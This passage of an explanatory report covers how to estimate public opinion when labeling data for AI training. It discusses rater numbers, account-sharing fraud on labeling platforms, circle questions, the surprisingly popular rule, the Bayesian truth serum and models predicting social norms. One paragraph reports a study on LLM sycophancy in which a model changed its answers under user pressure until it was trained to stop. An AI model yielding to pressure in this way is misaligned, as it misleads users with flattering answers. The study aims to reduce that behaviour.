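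Those calculations treated every rating as if it came from a new person, but in practice one harsh rater may label dozens of items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by tracking raters across items. When they scored models on how closely they matched the spread of human ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 in a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 in a set of chatbot conversations. When they scored models against the most common rating, one rater per comment remained the best use of money in the toxicity dataset, though the total ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500.

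The number of raters needed varies by task. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that, for machine translation, rating many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) reports that rankings of speech systems in Indian languages stabilized with 100 to 200 raters in total. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest that 20 raters per item are enough to link polarization to particular groups.

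None of these numbers would be enough to identify a close majority reliably. If 46% of people object to a comment, a developer would need about 420 independent, representative raters on that comment alone to have a 95% chance of finding that fewer than half object. Keeping the share of raters who object, with its uncertainty, is more realistic than forcing a yes or no.

Better ways of combining ratings can partly replace extra raters. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 Thai crowdworkers 1,020 questions about social attitudes. They trained a small neural network to predict the spread of answers in one half of the group from the answers of a few people in the other half. On a five-point scale, the network needed 44% fewer people than a method based on simple averaging to predict equally well. With yes-or-no answers, it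 needed almost as many people as the averaging method. Answers on a detailed scale reveal much more than a yes or no about whether someone is habitually harsh, which the network can allow for.

The network learned to predict other members of the same pool, so it would reproduce any skew they shared. A developer could instead train it on answers from a probability sample, so that it learns how the everyday raters differ from the public. The researchers did not test this, and it would work only for topics where those differences stay about the same.

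### When the records are wrong

Quotas and weights rely on knowing who the raters are. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on labeling platforms. Pay depends on a worker's country, so people in Kenya, India and elsewhere try to work through European or North American accounts and share the earnings with the owners. They use residential proxies, which route their connection through a home in the account's country. Reporters found advertisements for Outlier and Prolific accounts, among others. Outlier belongs to the data company Scale AI.

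One man in Kenya said he had been working on a Canadian account whose owner let him keep half the pay. Another said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Some account sales are scams. A reporter paid 100 dollars for an account and never received it. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every worker's identity and deactivates accounts when necessary, but did not say whether it could be sure who was doing the work. The investigation can't show how common it is for people to work on accounts that aren't theirs.

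Even a few false records can undo the weighting, because the scarcest group gets the largest weights. Suppose that members of B operate five of the 20 accounts that the developer has recorded as A. Then 40% of the supposed A raters object instead of 30%, and the weighted share is

0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 70% = 52%.

Shared accounts also spoil limits on referral chains, since one person with several accounts looks like several raters who have never met.

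## Asking raters about other people, and scoring the answers

Recruiting and weighting raters doesn't change what each rater believes about the public. A developer can instead ask raters to describe people they know or predict one another's answers. A developer can also use a language model to estimate what the public thinks.

### Asking about contacts instead of "most people"

A circle question asks a rater about the people she knows, so she doesn't have to generalize from them to the public. A version for labeling comments might read: "Think of the adults you have talked to in the past month. What percentage of them would find this comment offensive, and what percentage would not?" The developer then averages the raters' answers. Asking for both percentages guards against the errors that one-sided questions caused in the experiment on question forms.

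In the two-group example, a representative pool gives the correct 46% with either the circle question or the own-view question. The circle question is more precise because each answer covers several people. With 100 representative raters who each have ten contacts and describe them accurately, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points for the circle question and 5 for the own-view question.

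The circle question also reduces the bias from a skewed pool of raters. When 80% of raters come from B, the own-view share (62%) is 16 points too high, while the circle average (54%) is 8 points too high. With two groups whose members all have equally many contacts, the error of the circle average is the error of the own-view share multiplied by the Coleman index, which is 0.5 here. So the circle question helps most when people mix widely, and doesn't help when they know only members of their own group.

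### How circle questions did in elections

Elections are a useful test because predictions can be checked against the vote count. In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) added circle questions to two polls before the 2016 US presidential election and one before the 2017 French election. Participants said what percentage of their contacts would vote, then how those votes would divide between the candidates. In *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties*, Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues (2022) made the same comparison in the Netherlands and Sweden. The table shows the average error per candidate or party, in percentage points.

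| Election | Own-vote question | Circle question |
|---|---|---|
| United States 2016, GfK poll | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| United States 2016, University of Southern California (USC) poll | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| France 2017, first round | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| France 2017, second round | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Netherlands 2017 | 1.45 | 1.26 |
| Sweden 2018 | 2.20 | 1.41 |

The circle question had the smaller average error every time, though the difference was negligible in the USC poll. The American results are also weaker than these averages suggest, because most of the improvement came from minor candidates, whose support the own-vote question overstated. The circle question was less accurate on the margin between Clinton and Trump, which matters because a yes-or-no label resembles a race between two candidates. Clinton won the popular vote by 2.1 points. In the GfK poll, the own-vote question put her ahead by 3.0 points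 and the circle question by 6.5. In the USC poll, the own-vote question put Trump ahead by 1.5 points and the circle question by 3.9. But the circle question did much better in the second French round, which also had two candidates. It gave Macron 64.2%, compared with 62.3% from the own-vote question and 66.1% in the election.

Part of the advantage probably comes from hearing about more people. In the GfK poll, the standard error for Clinton's share fell from 1.22 to 0.78 points, about as much as if the pollster had interviewed 2.4 times as many people. The gain may matter more in small samples. The two American polls averaged only 27 and 44 participants per state. Asking about social circles predicted the right winner in 67% of states in the first poll and 77% in the second, compared with 65% and 61% for asking participants about their own votes. A comment usually has even fewer raters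 than these polls had participants per state.

People may also describe their friends more candidly than themselves. Before the first French round, participants' answers about their own plans implied a turnout of 89.6%, while their answers about contacts implied 74.7%, much closer to the actual 75.8%. Similarly, a rater who isn't bothered by a slur may not want to say so, but may be willing to say that it wouldn't bother her friends. However, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found no significant advantage to asking about contacts when predicting support for populist parties in the Netherlands or Sweden, where people might have been embarrassed to admit their own vote.

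Circle reports can lag behind a change in opinion. In the 2017 Dutch election, the Labour Party fell from 38 seats to 9, with 5.7% of the vote. More than a month earlier, the estimate of its vote share was 10.2% from participants' own answers and 14.0% from their circle reports. Perhaps participants assumed that friends who used to vote Labour still would. Raters could similarly assume that their friends still find a word acceptable when it has recently become offensive.

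Pollsters also have a counterpart to the consensus question, which is to ask people who will win. *What Do Your Friends Think?* (2018) notes that researchers generally consider this more efficient than asking people about their own votes. But the answers also reflect what people have read. In the USC poll, participants gave Clinton a 53.4% chance of winning and Trump 42.5%, at a time when the media expected Clinton to win comfortably.

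### When the average is unbiased

The average of the circle reports equals the true share of people who hold a view if four conditions are met. The pool of raters must represent the population, or the developer must correct it by post-stratification. Raters' reports must be right on average. Contacts must be mutual. People who hold the view must not carry more weight in other people's circles than people who don't.

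The last condition is the hardest to check. In the earlier example, a person has three friends who don't know each other. If only she objects to a comment, 25% of this group of four objects. Each friend knows only her, so each reports that 100% of their contacts object. She reports 0%, so the average report is 75%. A person's weight in this average is the sum, over everyone who knows them, of 1 divided by that contact's own number of contacts. Her weight is 3, and each friend's weight is 1/3. If everyone has ten contacts, everyone's weight is 1.

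*Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) gives a less extreme case, using the friendships in a karate club. If eight particular members of the 34-person club held an unpopular belief, all but two of the other 26 would see that belief in at least half of their friends. Reports from the whole club would then average at least 35%, although the true share would be 24%.

Choosing better-connected raters does not remove this bias. *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks* (2019) analyses a poll of randomly chosen contacts of people in the network, who tend to be better connected. The poll asks them how common a trait is among their own contacts. Their answers vary less, but the poll's estimate is still biased by the difference between how common the trait is among people's contacts and how common it is overall.

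An American poll in 2022 may have had this problem. *Polling by asking people about their neighbors* (Gelman, 2024) reports that participants' own votes split roughly evenly between the parties, but a question about friends, family and coworkers put Republicans 12 points ahead among registered voters. Gelman suggests that Republicans may have had more contacts or talked about their politics more openly. If the parties' supporters mixed at random, Republicans would need about 27% more contacts than Democrats to produce that lead. Differences in openness could also affect labels, since people who take offence may say so more often than those who don't. Gelman recommends post-stratifying such polls, but that would not help if participants of every kind had heard more from Republicans.

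Galesic and Bruine de Bruin reported that, in the 2020 election, their questions about social circles and expected state winners wrongly pointed to a narrow Trump victory in the Electoral College. Their poll had too few participants per state to forecast state results well, but early counts suggested that these questions had a lower average error across states than the traditional ones.

All of these tests concern votes, so using circle questions for labels is an extrapolation. People discuss elections for months and often know how their friends will vote. Few raters will have heard their friends discuss the comment on the screen, so they would have to guess, and the Konstanz students' guesses about acquaintances drew on their own habits. If every rater assumed that her friends react as she does, the circle average would equal the own-view share, which is 62% in the skewed pool.

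Time is another obstacle. Dutch participants needed 2.2 minutes on average to answer the own-vote and circle questions, which each listed 13 parties. Asking about a single comment would take less time, but a rater with thousands of comments to label could not think carefully about her friends for each one. A developer could more easily ask about a few hundred comments and compare the results with those of a proper survey.

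### Answers that are more common than predicted

Under the surprisingly popular rule, each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule then picks the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) explains the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many others will get it wrong. Suppose that 60% of people say yes, and that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. People who know these two figures but aren't sure which case they are in will predict something in between, such as 75%. The actual 60% is lower than that prediction, so "no", the correct answer,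 is surprisingly popular.

The researchers tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge, the only questions they gave to Mechanical Turk workers. Those workers' average predictions were between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, compared with 22% of questions in the other studies, so the rule had few chances to overturn a majority. Raters who have to predict reactions to an unfamiliar comment may also guess close to 50%.

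The art prices show how a shared belief can mislead a vote. For a work worth $100,000, a typical art professional had a 30% chance of correctly saying that it cost more than $30,000, but a majority vote was right only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The rule corrected for this by accepting the high price when only about 25% of voters chose it. Raters who share a belief that people nowadays take offence at everything might produce a similarly lopsided vote on a consensus question, which makes the rule appealing. Prelec and colleagues caution that it can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have. If that evidence is misleading, the answer may be wrong.

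Developers can experiment with *SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026), a public dataset of 12,384 responses from 1,152 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers ordered countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price, and in most versions of the task they also predicted how others would answer. The researchers compared the resulting rankings with the true ones using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. When workers ordered four items at a time and predicted the most common order, a standard voting method scored 0.13 on the votes alone and 0.54 with a version of the surprisingly popular rule. Another voting method improved from 0.40 to 0.62.

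Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the dataset could also help to train reward models, but all its questions have correct answers that some workers may know better than others. A question about a rater's own view, such as "Do you find this offensive?", has no such answer. If 46% of a representative pool objects, then about 46% of the population objects, whatever the raters predicted. Half of the students asked to wear the "Repent" sign agreed, and the average prediction was about 44%, so the rule would pick "agree". That answer was more common than people expected, but it was not a majority.

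### Paying for honest answers

Prelec had earlier used the same idea in a scoring system called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards people for honest answers that nobody can check. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) set out the formula in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. A person who gives answer k scores

ln(x<sub>k</sub> / ȳ<sub>k</sub>) + α Σ x<sub>j</sub> ln(y<sub>j</sub> / x<sub>j</sub>).

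Here x<sub>j</sub> is the share of people who gave answer j, y<sub>j</sub> is this person's prediction of that share, and ȳ<sub>k</sub> is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The sum runs over all answers, and α sets its weight. The first term, the information score, is positive when the person's answer is more common than the group predicted. The second term rewards good predictions and is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

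The information score relies on false consensus. An objector treats her own reaction as evidence that objecting is common, so she expects it to be more common than non-objectors will predict. Non-objectors expect the same of not objecting, so each group expects an honest answer to score best. With the urn's figures, objectors estimate that two thirds of people object, and everyone else estimates one third. In a large group of honest people, an objector then expects an information score of 0.14 for saying that she objects and −0.63 for saying that she doesn't. If people's views had no relation to their estimates, everyone would expect the same answer to score best, whatever they thought. False uniqueness would be worse, because it would reward people for hiding their views.

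Mytsyk and colleagues list the conditions that the guarantee of honesty depends on. Everyone must start from the same beliefs about how answers might be distributed, and know they share them. Their views must be independent draws from the true distribution. People with different views must draw different conclusions about everyone else. The group must be large, and its members must try to maximize their scores. Rater pools easily break the first two conditions. Raters in A and B have seen different people's reactions, so they don't start from the same beliefs. Raters who come from the same source are not independent draws from the population.

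The prediction part of the score also has the wrong target for a consensus label. It compares predictions with the pool's answers, because no others are available. In the skewed pool, a rater who predicts the pool's 62% scores 0, while one who predicts the population's true 46% loses about 0.05. Over many comments, raters could learn to predict the pool's answers instead of the public's.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the score to train a language model instead of paying people. The model answered each true-or-false question several times while a user pressed for a particular answer, and each response included a prediction of how the others would answer. Higher-scoring responses had more influence on the model. Without using the correct answers, the training cut the rate at which the model changed its answer under pressure from 23% to 4% and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%.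 But the respondents were all copies of one model, and the researchers point out that the distribution of their answers describes the model's own belief, which may be false. If the model is confidently wrong about what the public finds offensive, its honest answers will also be wrong.

### The rule in a skewed pool

The skewed pool is a harder test of the surprisingly popular rule than the question about Pennsylvania's capital. If raters in the pool predict from their own circles, they expect 54% to object on average, but 62% do, so the rule picks "object" even though most of the population does not.

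Whatever the numbers, the circle average lies between the pool's share and the population's as long as the raters' circles are partly mixed and their reports are accurate. The answer that the pool over-represents will therefore always be surprisingly popular. The surprise here comes from having hired too many people from B, rather than from a minority who know more than the rest, as in the Philadelphia case.

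The same thing happens if the developer applies the rule to "Would most people object?", which does have a correct answer. Everyone in B says yes, so 80% of the skewed pool does. Suppose raters know how their own contacts would answer and expect other raters to answer in the same proportions. Raters in A then predict 20% yes, because a fifth of their contacts are in B, and raters in B predict 70%. The average prediction is 60%, which is below the actual 80%, so the wrong answer, "yes", is both the majority answer and the surprisingly popular one.

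The 8-point gap between 62% and 54% could still warn a developer that the pool is skewed. In principle, it could even correct the share. If h is the Coleman index, the true share is

(circle average − h × own-view share) / (1 − h) = (54% − 0.5 × 62%) / 0.5 = 46%.

But the developer has to know h for whichever trait skewed the pool. Guessing 0.4 gives an estimate of 49%, and guessing 0.6 gives 42%. Errors in the raters' reports distort the estimate more. If raters forget a fifth of the objectors they know, the circle average falls to 43% and the formula gives 24%.

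A gap does not prove that a pool is skewed, either. In a representative pool with the same forgetful raters, 46% would object and the circle average would be 37%, a 9-point gap much like the one in the skewed pool. The gap can also vanish in a badly skewed pool if raters know who their fellow raters are and correctly predict that 62% of them will object. Developers therefore need to tell raters clearly whose reactions to predict.

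Yamashita, Sakurai and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Surprisingly Popular Voting for Opinion Aggregation on Social Networks*, simulated people who predict others' opinions based on the people they are connected to. Using these connections was important to how well the voting rule worked. But depending on the shape of the network, predictions could still differ from the actual distribution of opinions, which greatly affected the result. The simulations support the worry that the rule's success depends on whom people know, though they do not show how large the effect would be in a real rater pool.

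### Letting a language model estimate the norm

A language model is trained on far more people's opinions than any rater has heard from friends, so it might estimate public opinion better. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviours with one of 15 places, such as laughing at a job interview. The study used ratings from 555 Americans, who each judged how appropriate 50 of the scenarios were on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since retired, to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

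The model's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the averages. They were also closer to the averages than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 came closer than 97.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 came closer than 96.0%.

The comparison favours the models because the participants gave their own ratings and did not try to predict the average. Suppose that half of them rate a behaviour 3 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 5, so everyone is 2 points away from it, even if they all know exactly how opinion is divided. A model that answers 5 beats every one of them. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that the comparison is still meaningful, because a judgement of appropriateness is largely a report of what a person takes the shared norm to be. That is plausible for singing in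 church, but less so where people know that they disagree with the majority. Asking the participants to predict the average as well would have settled the question.

The study shows that models can estimate average ratings well, but not that they estimate public opinion better than people do. An average also doesn't show how divided people are. A 5 could mean that everyone is lukewarm or that some people strongly approve and others strongly object, and a developer who wants to know what share of people object needs to distinguish these cases.

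The models still made some errors. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while participants gave it 6.4 on average. It rated running at a football game at 7.8, compared with their 4.6. Strimling and colleagues report that errors were correlated across models, so averaging several models' estimates would remove less error than if the errors were independent. For example, averaging three equally accurate models whose errors correlated at 0.6 would reduce the typical error by about 14%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent.

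*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison of people and models, because both answered the same question. In the study, 123 people labeled the emotions in their own social media posts, then other people and five models tried to identify what each writer had felt. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.40. People of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, and people who differed from the writer on at least two of these scored 0.28. The models did better mainly because they found more of the emotions that writers had reported. The emotions they named were correct no more often than those named by people similar to the writer. Neither people nor models did well, and guessing one writer's feelings is a different task from estimating a norm.

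Models seem to do worse at predicting how people respond to a breach of a norm. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 871 people on 450 scenarios adapted from Social Chemistry 101. People often expected observers to do nothing, and gave this answer 60% of the time when the observer was a stranger. All six models predicted too much punishment, such as gossip or confrontation, and matched people's answers less well the more distant the observer was from the person who broke the norm. The models' ratings of emotional intensity also varied less than people's, which is a drawback if the developer wants to know how much people disagree. Scenarios had as few as three human raters each, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

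A model could also show false consensus. A developer could test for this with Krueger and Clement's measure by asking the model whether it finds each of many comments offensive and what share of the public would object, then comparing its estimates with a representative survey. Strimling and colleagues' method can't reveal false consensus because they asked the models only to estimate the average. Mytsyk and colleagues collected both an answer and a prediction from each response, but the predictions were about other responses from the same model, not about the public.

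A model that projects its own judgments onto other people would be a particular problem if those judgments came from skewed labels. If it were trained on the reactions of the pool in which 62% object, it might learn to classify similar comments as objectionable, then estimate that most people object to them. Its estimate would agree with the labels, so a developer who used the model to check them would find nothing wrong.
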